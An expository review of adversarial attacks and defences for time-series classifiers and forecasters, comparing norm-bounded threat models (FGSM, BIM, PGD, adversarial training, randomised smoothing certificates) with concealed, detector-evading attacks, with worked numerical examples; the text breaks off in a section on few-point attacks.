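# Norm-bounded and concealed attacks as threat models for time-series robustness

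## Time-series models, adversarial perturbations and threat models

A time series is a sequence of measurements, usually ordered by time, such as a heartbeat trace, the hourly load on a power grid or the noise of an engine. Neural networks now classify and predict time series in medicine, finance and energy, but small deliberate changes to the input can cause them to make serious errors. Researchers design these changes, called adversarial attacks, because real attackers might use them and because they show how a model behaves in the worst case. Testing a model this way requires a rule for what the attacker may change. Time-series researchers took their first rule from image recognition, where the attacker may change every pixel slightly, and they now disagree about whether it suits signals.

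### Tasks, windows and benchmark data

Recurring tasks in this literature include classification and forecasting. In classification, the model receives a whole series and returns one label from a fixed list. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) attacks, among others, a network that classifies coffee beans as Arabica or Robusta from their spectra. A spectrum does not run over time, but the field treats any ordered list of real numbers as a time series. In forecasting, the model reads the last L values, called the look-back window, and predicts the next H, called the horizon.

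Anomaly detection is the task of finding points or stretches of a time series that depart from normal behaviour. The model scores each time step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score is often the difference between the actual signal and the detector's prediction or reconstruction of it. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts as anomalies not only extreme values but also values that are ordinary overall but unusual in their context, breaks in trend, shape or seasonality, and channels that stop moving together as they normally do. An anomaly detector can be the target of an attack or a defence that protects another model.

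*Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) describes splitting a long series into windows of W points, each starting S points after the last, so that the model sees only one window at a time. In the notation of *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026), a series of T values with a step of one point yields N = T − L − H + 1 pairs, each with L input values and H target values. A year of hourly readings (T = 8,760) with L = 96 and H = 24 gives 8,641 pairs, and almost every reading appears in 96 different inputs. An attack that treats each input separately can therefore give one reading 96 different false values, although the original log holds only one value for it. Some researchers now optimise a single perturbation across all the windows that share a reading. *Adversarial Robustness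 of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) reports one such attack on a classifier of particle-accelerator signals, which flipped the predictions in a short targeted stretch.

Most classification experiments use rescaled series. z-normalisation subtracts the mean μ of a series from each value and divides by the standard deviation σ:

zₜ = (xₜ − μ) / σ

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) justifies z-normalisation with GunPoint, a dataset that tracks the height of an actor's hand on video. If the camera zooms in, or the actor wears high heels in a later recording, the raw values change but the z-normalised values do not.

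A change of 0.1 on z-normalised data is a tenth of a standard deviation, or 40 watts on a power series with a standard deviation of 400 watts. If a classifier normalises its own input, adding the same constant to every raw reading has no effect. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) lists four large pretrained forecasters (TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai) with a reversible normalisation, which restores the offset at the end, so adding a constant to their input also shifts the forecast.

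Most classification studies take their labelled series from the UCR archive, which researchers at the University of California, Riverside, opened in 2002 with 16 datasets. It held 85 by 2015 and 128 by 2018, and *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) counted 143 single-variable problems in the joint UEA/UCR repository. Each dataset has a fixed split into training and test series so that other researchers can reproduce a result exactly. The first 85 datasets were z-normalised when released, but some of the 43 newer ones were not, according to *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024).

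The archive is convenient, but critics object that its patterns are neatly aligned and of equal length, and that every series belongs to exactly one class. Dau and colleagues answer these critics at length. In the Cricket data, each signal is one of twelve umpire's gestures, though the umpire makes no gesture for perhaps 99% of a real match. Some of the datasets are also tiny. Beef has 30 training series and 30 test series.

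### Perturbations and their size

A perturbation δ is the attacked series minus the original, δ = x′ − x. Three norms commonly measure its size. The L0 norm counts the points that changed. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change at any point. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a study of attacks on image classifiers, introduced a separate attack for each norm.

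If an attacker changes the five-point series (0, 1, 2, 1, 0) to (0, 1.3, 2, 0.6, 0), the perturbation is (0, 0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Its L0 norm is 2, its L2 norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and its L∞ norm is 0.4. If the attacker instead raises all five points by 0.3, the L0 norm is 5, the L2 norm is about 0.67, and the L∞ norm is 0.3. The second attack is therefore smaller than the first in L∞ but larger in L0 and L2.

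The same L∞ budget also allows a perturbation with a larger L2 norm when the series is longer. If every point may move by up to 0.1, the L2 norm can reach 0.1 × √T for a series of T points, which is 0.49 for 24 points and 2.24 for 500.

### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

An attacker can use the same kind of calculation that trains a network, but compute how the loss (the network's error relative to the correct answer) changes with each input value rather than each weight, and then shift the input to increase the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why tiny shifts are enough to change the output substantially. The model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m and the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its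 weight's sign, the output grows by ε·m·n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input moves by only ε.

Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the idea to any network whose gradient the attacker can compute, with L for the loss and y for the correct label:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The attack moves every point up or down by exactly ε, except where the gradient is zero, and requires one gradient computation. The same method applies to forecasting, with the squared forecast error as the loss.

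Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step with a smaller size α. This is the basic iterative method (BIM), or iFGSM:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Clip( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵏ, y)) ), starting from x⁰ = x

Clipping moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, a point whose gradient stays positive is 0.04 from its original value after one step and 0.08 after two. The third step would take it to 0.12, so clipping reduces the change to 0.1. The attacker recomputes the gradient at every step, so a point can reverse direction if its first move was a poor one. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) gives iFGSM without the clipping and uses ε for the step size, so T steps can move a point by as much as T·ε. Values of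 ε from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, replaces the clip with a general projection Π onto the set of allowed inputs:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵏ, y)) )

Under an L∞ budget, PGD's projection is the same as BIM's clipping, and the practical difference is that PGD starts from a random point inside the permitted range. It is often run from many such points, which makes it less likely to get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. All three attacks are still in regular use, and *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev et al., 2026) calls them the standard first-order baselines.

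Each of them needs gradients, and therefore access to the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attacks lie between the two, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. These categories are not strictly separate, because an attacker can build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Even full access does not always provide a usable gradient. Two of the pretrained forecasters, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, sort values into discrete bins, and *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* classes them as incompatible with direct gradient attacks.

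The same machinery serves defence. In adversarial training, the programmer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers on the attacked examples. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and FGSM-attacked examples equal weight in the loss. On a benchmark of handwritten digits, their network's error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues then stated the general problem:

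min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that produces the highest loss on each example. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses the weights θ that minimise the average of those worst losses. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary gradient descent on the attacked examples approximates the outer minimum. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their digit classifier kept an accuracy above 89%, and a classifier of small colour photographs kept 46%. A low value of the inner maximum would guarantee safety from every perturbation in the permitted set. However, PGD can miss the true maximum, and the formula does not cover perturbations outside the set.

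### The first large test on time series

Until 2019 almost all of this work concerned images. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found only one earlier attack on time-series classification, against a nearest-neighbour classifier on a single simulated dataset. They applied FGSM and BIM, nearly unchanged, to all 85 UCR datasets available at the time. Their target was a ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections, trained for 1,500 epochs on each dataset's original training split. They set ε to 0.1, following the image papers, kept a software library's defaults for BIM's other settings, and perturbed the test series without using the test labels.

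ResNet's accuracy fell by 43.2% on average under FGSM and by 56.89% under BIM. These appear to be percentage points, because the reported drops of 56.7% and 66.7% on Beef correspond to 17 and 20 of its 30 test series. On Ham, which separates Spanish from French cured ham, BIM cut accuracy from 80% to 21%. On FordA, where the model diagnoses a car fault from 500 measurements of engine noise, FGSM lowered accuracy by 57.9% and BIM by 70.2%, and BIM with a larger ε brought it close to zero. The perturbations also transferred to a second network that was not used to generate them, lowering its accuracy by 38.2% for FGSM and 42.8% for BIM.

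Only DiatomSizeReduction resisted both attacks entirely, and the network's accuracy on it was just 30% before any attack. Short series held up better than long ones. ItalyPowerDemand, with 24 points per series, was the second hardest dataset to attack, and the plotted example needed an ε of at least 0.3. This matches the linear argument, in which an attacker with the same ε and average weight can change the model's output about 21 times as much with 500 points as with 24. Three simulated datasets were also among the six hardest to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that this is because people designed them around obvious patterns, but they did not test the idea.

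The experiment showed that image attacks work on time-series networks, but it covered only one attacked architecture, one main value of ε and one split per dataset. It did not establish whether anyone would notice that the series had been altered.

### Threat models and the dispute over permitted changes

A figure such as "accuracy fell by 57%" means little unless we know what the attacker was allowed to do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to specify this for every defence in a threat model that covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, the claim that a defence works could be refuted either by no experiment or by any experiment.

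The attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong label or one particular wrong label. In forecasting it may be a prediction that is too high, and in anomaly detection it may be a missed anomaly. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the defence, since a design rarely stays secret. The attacker's capabilities cover which changes are permitted and when the attacker can make them. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) gives the defender a large stock of clean history and lets the attacker add a signal only to data that arrive once the forecaster is running. NIST calls attacks on inputs at this stage evasion attacks and distinguishes them from poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training.

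With the three parts specified, robustness can be measured as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst permitted perturbation. Computing this exactly is usually intractable, so researchers run the strongest attack they have and report the model's accuracy under it. That figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may cause more errors.

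Researchers disagree about which changes a threat model should allow. One rule limits their size, so the attacker may add any δ whose norm is at most ε. Carlini and colleagues concede that this matches real threats poorly, but defend it because it is precise enough to measure progress against. A second rule counts an attack only if it also escapes notice by a person or a detector. Sokerin and colleagues find that attacks within the usual L2 and L∞ limits leave visible marks on a signal, and they train a discriminator to act as the detector. A third rule uses the structure and source of the data to allow only changes that a sensor, a physical process or an intruder could actually have produced. The requirement by Su and colleagues that one reading carry one false value is an example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) looked for a real product or service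 whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable from the original and found no compelling case, which casts doubt on the view that invisibility is essential.

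## The case for judging defences by norm-bounded attacks

Researchers who use norm-bounded attacks value them because the set of allowed changes can be defined in one line of mathematics and stays the same from one paper to the next. Anyone can search this set for the worst case, and for some models it is possible to prove that no change in the set succeeds. Few of these researchers believe that real attackers measure their changes in L∞.

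Mądry and colleagues made this argument in 2017 against existing defences, many of which were designed to stop particular known attacks. Such a defence might stop FGSM, but nobody could say what else it would stop. Their min-max training starts instead from the set of allowed perturbations, so a low worst-case loss means a low loss under every attack in that set, including attacks not yet invented. They used the L∞ ball because earlier work on images had, and left better measures of perceptual similarity to future research.

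### Searching for the worst case

The guarantee fails if PGD gets stuck at a poor local maximum. To test for this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, but the loss was almost the same at each. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. Cryptographers similarly design codes to resist opponents with limited computing time. The evidence for the conjecture comes from two image datasets, and it cannot rule out an isolated higher maximum that all the runs missed.

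Searching for the worst case is also useful when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, so they will almost never distinguish this system from a perfect one. An attack that searches for inputs with higher loss is much more likely to find it. An engineer whose model will process noisy sensor data for years might run PGD for this reason alone.

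A stated norm bound also determines what counts as breaking a defence. If its designers claim robustness to L2 perturbations of norm up to 1.5, an attack under a different limit may be useful research, but in Carlini and colleagues' view it does not refute the claim. Stated bounds made it possible to test time-series defences side by side. *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* (2023) describes a 2020 benchmark by Siddiqui and colleagues, which tested adversarial training and two other defences from image recognition against FGSM, PGD and three black-box attacks. Forecasting researchers also began with borrowed methods. According to Su and colleagues, Mode and Hoque ran FGSM and BIM against three kinds of forecasting network.

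The practice continues in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025), which compares seven augmentation-based defences to adversarial training, using six white-box gradient attacks on UCR data. The paper also criticises earlier studies for carrying attacks over from images without considering the distinctive properties of time series.

### An exact worst case for a forecaster

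For a linear forecaster, nobody has to search at all. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas analyse a forecaster called Spacetime. It is a state-space model, which keeps a hidden vector (the state), multiplies it by a fixed matrix at each time step and adds the new reading. Spacetime's encoder processes the look-back window in this way, and its decoder then runs forward on its own predictions. If the nonlinear layers simply pass their input through, the forecast is H·u, where u is the look-back window and H is a fixed matrix. A perturbation δ changes the forecast by Hδ, and the largest change that an L2 budget of 1 allows is

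max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1 of ‖Hδ‖₂ = σ_max(H)

Here σ_max(H) is the largest singular value of H, the largest factor by which H can stretch a vector. The same calculation also gives the worst perturbation.

A forecaster that extends the straight line through the last two readings, a and b, predicts 2b − a. Its H is the row (−1, 2), whose largest singular value is √5, or about 2.24. The worst perturbation of norm 1 lowers a by 0.45 and raises b by 0.89, which raises the forecast by 2.24.

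Anand and Pappas derive design advice from the formula for H. If the encoder's matrix has a spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) above 1, the bound on the forecast error can grow exponentially with the length of the look-back window. If the decoder is unstable when it runs on its own predictions, the bound can grow exponentially with the horizon. They trained small linear predictors on a noisy sine wave, and the error under attack rose with both the window length and the horizon. However, the encoder's spectral radius was between 0.87 and 0.93 in the runs that lengthened the window, so those runs did not test an unstable encoder.

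Anand and Pappas themselves prefer a different threat model. They argue that real attackers worry about detection, not an arbitrary energy limit, so their main attacker may make any change that does not raise the alarm rate. They trained one forecaster of hourly electricity use against attacks limited by a neural-network detector, and another against attacks clipped at a fixed size. Under attack, the first had a mean absolute error of 225 and the second 154, but the perturbation was also larger for the first, with a norm of 634 compared with 397. They divide error by norm to get 0.35 and 0.39, and conclude that training against the detector makes a model about 10% more robust. The comparison is weak because the two models were tested on different attacks, and at only 50 points in the series. It also uses the norm to put the two results on a common scale.

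In another of their experiments, on a dataset of US births, PGD raised the forecaster's mean absolute error only from 379.1 on clean data to 379.5. An attack that rescaled the input without computing gradients raised it to 922.4. A detector limited both attacks, so this does not refute the conjecture about PGD in norm balls, but it shows that a gradient search can fall far short of the worst case on a forecaster.

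### What a proof over the ball covers

A proof that no perturbation in the ball changes a model's output for a given series also shows that every concealed attack inside the ball fails. The proof doesn't depend on what the detector looks for or how attentive the human observer is, so it still holds if the operator replaces the detector. This containment argument is the best reason for someone who fears concealed attacks to care about norm balls.

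A norm-bounded guarantee offers no protection against concealed attacks outside the ball, and for time series these can be large. A shift of one time step may be hard to notice in a long recording, but it turns (0, 0, 3, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 0, 3, 0), a perturbation with an L∞ norm of 3 and an L2 norm of 4.2. Anand and Pappas describe a more dangerous case, the zero-dynamics attack, in which the attacker's signal can grow beyond any fixed norm bound. It makes the model's hidden state grow very large while the encoder's output, and with it the detector's score, hardly changes.

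The argument also needs a proof of robustness, since PGD can miss a concealed attack inside the ball. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue that certificates can end the cycle in which each new defence falls to a new attack. Before deployment, a tester can measure the share of held-out inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies. If the held-out inputs are representative, no attacker limited to the ball can push expected accuracy below that share. The theorem behind this bound assumes that inputs with different labels lie at least 2ε apart and that the true label never changes inside the ball. After deployment, the system can try to certify each input and, if it fails, refuse to answer or call a person.

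Exact checking of a neural network is NP-complete, so the time it takes can increase sharply as the network grows. Mangal and colleagues cite methods that took up to five minutes per input and settled at most 80% of inputs on a small network. Most practical certificates therefore come from methods that may fail to certify a safe model.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid looking inside the network at all. Their method takes any classifier f, makes many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and lets f vote on them. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the most votes. Let pA be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then provably gives the same answer under every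 perturbation whose L2 norm is less than

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

The proof for two classes starts from the fact that a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖₂. We know only that f assigns a share pA of the original cloud to class A, so the guarantee must hold for the worst such f. The worst f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, because the shift then carries as much of the cloud as possible across the boundary. With this f, class A has a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) of the votes after the shift. It keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the formula above with pB = 1 − pA.

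With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. Within that radius, an attacker can move a single point of a 140-point series by 0.64, or every point by 0.64/√140 (about 0.054). The noise is far larger than the radius, with a typical L2 norm of 0.5 × √140, or about 5.9. The original classifier must therefore correctly classify series much more distorted than any the certificate covers.

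This radius does not cover the L∞ budget of 0.1 that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used, which allows an L2 norm of up to 1.18 on a series of 140 points. Covering that norm with the same noise would require a pA of about 0.991.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from random samples, and each certificate holds with a chosen high probability. They also proved that Gaussian smoothing cannot certify anything outside the L2 ball of this radius without further knowledge of f, because for any perturbation with a larger norm, some classifier with the same pA and pB would change its smoothed answer.

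Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, tested smoothing on UCR data, using an earlier and somewhat looser formula for the radius. The table shows their results for a single convolutional network at two noise levels. The "per step" columns divide the average radius by the square root of the series length to give the change an attacker could make at every step.

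| Dataset (length) | Accuracy, σ = 0.4 | Radius | Per step | Accuracy, σ = 1.6 | Radius | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntheticControl (60) | 99.7% | 0.902 | 0.116 | 98.7% | 1.182 | 0.153 |
| CBF (128) | 100.0% | 0.979 | 0.087 | 93.1% | 2.051 | 0.181 |
| ChlorineConcentration (166) | 59.5% | 0.243 | 0.019 | 54.8% | 3.228 | 0.251 |
| CricketX (300) | 83.1% | 0.814 | 0.047 | 78.5% | 2.078 | 0.120 |

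At the lower noise level, only SyntheticControl reaches a certified radius of 0.1 per step. More noise widens the radius and lowers accuracy somewhat, but ChlorineConcentration is an outlier, with the largest radius in the table and the lowest accuracy. Every network that Dong and colleagues trained on it at σ = 1.6 scored between 53.7% and 55.1% on its three classes. Probably the noise drowned out the signal and the networks learned to give nearly every series the same label. A model that gives every input the same label has an unlimited certified radius, so a radius means little without the accuracy.

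Dong and colleagues also attacked the smoothed models with PGD. On ChlorineConcentration, with an L2 budget of 0.25, smoothing at σ = 0.4 cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 55%. Their own variant, which blanks out about a tenth of the series in five different ways and averages the outputs before each vote, cut it to 24%. With a budget of 1.0, the rates rose to 96% for plain smoothing and 84% for the variant. They judge that plain smoothing performs only modestly in time-series classification.

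For forecasting, *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) uses an L2 norm relative to the size of the input. Its smoothing method requires no retraining, so an operator can add it to a forecaster already in use.

### Attackers who ignore the norm

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, objects to norm balls as a model of security and describes two attackers who gain nothing from keeping a perturbation small. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers will accept a cropped picture. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

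Gilmer and colleagues also tested the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ perturbations. They altered only the background pixels, which left the digits readable, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. When they drew random lines across the images instead, they needed a median of six tries to find an error.

Many defences against small perturbations also make models err more often on unaltered inputs, and an attacker can exploit this by submitting such inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of three image models in which one robustly trained model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The PGD-trained model was never the best choice. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument. In his view, security depends on whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and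 FGSM finds such errors reliably even though they make up a tiny share of all possible inputs.

Carlini and colleagues reply that a model that fails within a small ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. That is convincing for the pirate, who can make all the small changes and many large ones, but less convincing for signals. An intruder who controls one sensor out of twenty cannot use most of the perturbations in the ball. The same is true of an intruder who must give each reading the same false value in every window that contains it, as in the particle-accelerator attack. A model might therefore fail the norm-bounded test and still be safe from both intruders.

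Mangal and colleagues defend the ball as a minimum requirement, because a safe model should at least withstand tiny changes. They add that nobody can define "looks the same" precisely enough for a proof. A second neural network could assess whether two inputs are alike, but an attacker might fool both it and the classifier, making the certificate worthless. This is a strong argument against basing a proof on what a person or a trained detector would notice. It is weaker against other exact distances, such as DTW, for which *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) offers certificates for anomaly detectors.

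According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy originally intended the norm ball as a toy problem. Points close to a labelled example can be given its label, so researchers get a large supply of new test inputs without labelling them by hand. The three hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems, but by 2018 the best ones had not.

### Changes that alter the true label

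Inherited labels are correct only if every point in the ball has the same true label as the centre. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this condition can fail badly. They took a digit classifier proven to be at least 87% accurate under L∞ perturbations of up to 0.4, and altered digits within that limit so that people would read them differently. On 100 digits altered by an automated method, the classifier returned the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched human readers' labels on only 63%. On 50 digits altered by hand, they matched on 12%. The proof was correct, but the ball was so large that it contained images of other digits.

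Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true label of x. A model that gives the same answer throughout a ball around x with radius greater than ε*(x) must be wrong somewhere inside it.

Suppose an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, has 140 points and a standard deviation of 0.25 millivolts, and doctors call it abnormal if one stretch of 15 points lies at least 0.1 millivolts above the baseline. Raising that stretch from the baseline to 0.1 millivolts above it moves each of the 15 points by 0.4 standard deviations, a perturbation with an L∞ norm of 0.4 and an L2 norm of 0.4 × √15, or about 1.55. A classifier with an L∞ certificate of 0.4 that correctly labelled the original trace normal would also have to label the altered trace normal, which would be wrong. An L2 budget does not distinguish this change from noise with the same L2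 norm spread evenly over the whole trace, which would move each point by only 0.13 standard deviations and leave the diagnosis unchanged.

Choosing a smaller budget only partly solves this problem. The L2 radius of 0.64 from the smoothing example excludes the change just described. But if the stretch already lies at 0.08 millivolts, another 0.02 millivolts changes the diagnosis, and that perturbation measures only 0.08 in L∞ and 0.31 in L2. Smaller budgets did help with the digits, where the automated method changed the human label on 37% of images at a budget of 0.4 and on 21% at 0.3. However, Tramèr and colleagues also found that models trained to resist perturbations below 0.1 missed more of these real changes than an undefended model did.

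Using a different distance would not remove the difficulty. An ideal distance would always place inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because a nearest-neighbour classifier that used it would make no errors. This result applies to both DTW and L2.

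This makes it hard to justify using the same ε for every time-series dataset. On z-normalised data, a perturbation of 0.1 may be trivial for an engine recording but enough to change the diagnosis for a borderline heartbeat. Tramèr and colleagues asked 40 people to relabel the altered digits. A hospital could similarly ask cardiologists to diagnose traces altered by perturbations of several sizes, and certify its classifier only up to the size at which their diagnoses begin to change.

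## The case for judging defences by attacks that go unnoticed

An operator who notices an attack can discard the suspicious series, inspect the sensor or ask a person to decide. Researchers who favour concealed attacks therefore conclude that the attacks worth defending against are those nobody notices. Wang, Du and colleagues (*TSFool*, 2022) go further and treat imperceptibility as part of the definition of an adversarial example. They complain that researchers have paid much more attention to success rates than to imperceptibility.

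Suppose a bank runs a detector in front of its classifier. One attack changes the labels of 90 out of 100 series, but the detector flags 85 of them, so 5 wrong labels get through. Another attack changes 60 labels, but the detector flags 10 of them, so 50 get through. Ranking by success rate would put the first attack ahead, although the second gets ten times as many wrong labels past the detector.

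*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a lending platform that judges applicants by their transaction histories, using a recurrent network (one that reads a series step by step). An applicant who sees only the platform's decisions alters recent transactions to get a loan approved. If the platform also screens for odd histories, the altered transactions have to pass that screen, and keeping the norm of the changes small helps the applicant only if it makes passing more likely.

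### Why small changes show up on a plot

*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compares changing one point of a series to changing a whole row or column of pixels in an image. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with what they call a toy case, in which they changed one pixel of a photograph and one point of a heartbeat trace, each by 37.72%. The changed pixel is hard to find, but the heartbeat trace has an obvious spike.

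Gradient attacks usually change every point and leave a different visible pattern. FGSM, and often BIM, moves points to one edge or the other of the permitted range. Where the gradient changes sign from one point to the next, the perturbation can jump by 2ε, which makes a smooth curve jagged. An attacker can make the jumps smaller by reducing ε, but then fewer attacks succeed.

This sawtooth has the same size under the usual norms as a much less conspicuous change. Raising every point of a flat ten-point series by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32. Alternately raising and lowering the points by 0.1 gives the same two norms. On a plot, the first series is still a flat line and the second is a zigzag.

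Detectors can also pick up such traces. Sokerin and colleagues report that Abdu-Aguye and colleagues treated attacked series as outliers and recognised FGSM and BIM attacks on UCR data with up to 97% accuracy. If an operator can filter out most FGSM and BIM attacks this easily, a model's accuracy under them is a poor measure of the errors that would remain after filtering.

### Smooth perturbations

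Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2022), in *Smooth perturbations for time series adversarial attacks*, responded by penalising jumps. The team tested the new attack at greater length in *Time series adversarial attacks* (2023). Their smooth gradient method (SGM) looks for the perturbation r that minimises

−μ · KL(f(x), f(x + r)) + α‖r‖₂ + λ Σ |rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁|

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's class probabilities have moved. The KL term has a minus sign, so minimising the whole expression pushes the prediction away from the original. The second term keeps r small, and the third adds up the jumps between neighbouring points. In the ten-point example, the third term is 0 for the raised line and 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 for the zigzag. The attack has no fixed budget. Pialla and colleagues set all three weights to 1 and use gradient descent to balance the terms.

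They measure the smoothness of the finished series separately, with

s(x) = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁)²

A straight line scores 0, and each interior point of the zigzag adds 0.16 to the sum. The smooth attack ranked first by this measure across the UCR archive, and BIM ranked last.

The target was InceptionTime, a convolutional network, on all 128 UCR datasets. The smooth attack succeeded about as often as BIM with ε = 0.1, and its perturbations had a smaller L2 norm on most datasets. Without the smoothness term, the same method changed more predictions on almost every dataset. On Beef and Car, success fell steadily as λ increased. Jagged perturbations evidently help to fool the network, so an attacker who avoids them succeeds less often.

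One series from the Beef dataset illustrates why Pialla and colleagues distrust norms as a measure of stealth. All the attacks they compared fooled the classifier on this series. The smooth perturbation had the largest L2 norm, but they could not see it in the plots. The Carlini and Wagner attack made the smallest perturbation, but it left a faint sawtooth. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a smaller norm means a less visible change, though it is only one series, and the researchers judged visibility themselves.

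They also trained a small convolutional network to tell clean series from attacked ones. The two groups were equal in size, so guessing would score 50%. The network reached 61.99% accuracy against BIM and 54.53% against the smooth attack, with the other attacks in between. This ranking fits their argument, but the low accuracy fits it less well, because BIM leaves the most jagged series and the network still did only 12 percentage points better than guessing. Pialla and colleagues suggest that a deeper network would do better.

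Adversarial training worked very well against the smooth attack. When Pialla and colleagues doubled each training set by adding attacked copies of its series, the attack's success rate fell on 122 of the 128 datasets and reached zero on 72. They explain that the smooth attack's series lie so close to the originals that a network easily learns to resist them. If so, concealed attacks might be easier to defend against than visible ones. However, some of the zeros may come from the attack's fixed weights, because against a tougher network the penalties can outweigh anything the attack gains by enlarging the perturbation. Lowering α let the attack fool the original network more often, and an attacker could try the same against the retrained one.

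Smooth changes can also alter the true label, the problem Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated on digits. Pialla and colleagues checked for this with a nearest-neighbour classifier that used dynamic time warping (DTW). On 18 of the datasets they list, it gave most attacked series the same label as before the attack. On three others, including pedestrian counts in Melbourne, it put every attacked series into a single class. The check is rough because the classifier can itself be wrong. The attack changed 83% of the network's predictions on a dataset of digits written in the air, which people can read when plotted, and the plotted digits looked the same as before.

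### Few altered points

Ding and colleagues start from a detector that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a series and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on normal series reconstructs unusual ones poorly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. They explain that this works so well on signals because real series of one kind occupy only a small, low-dimensional region (a manifold) in the space of all possible sequences, and an arbitrary perturbation is very likely to move a series off it.

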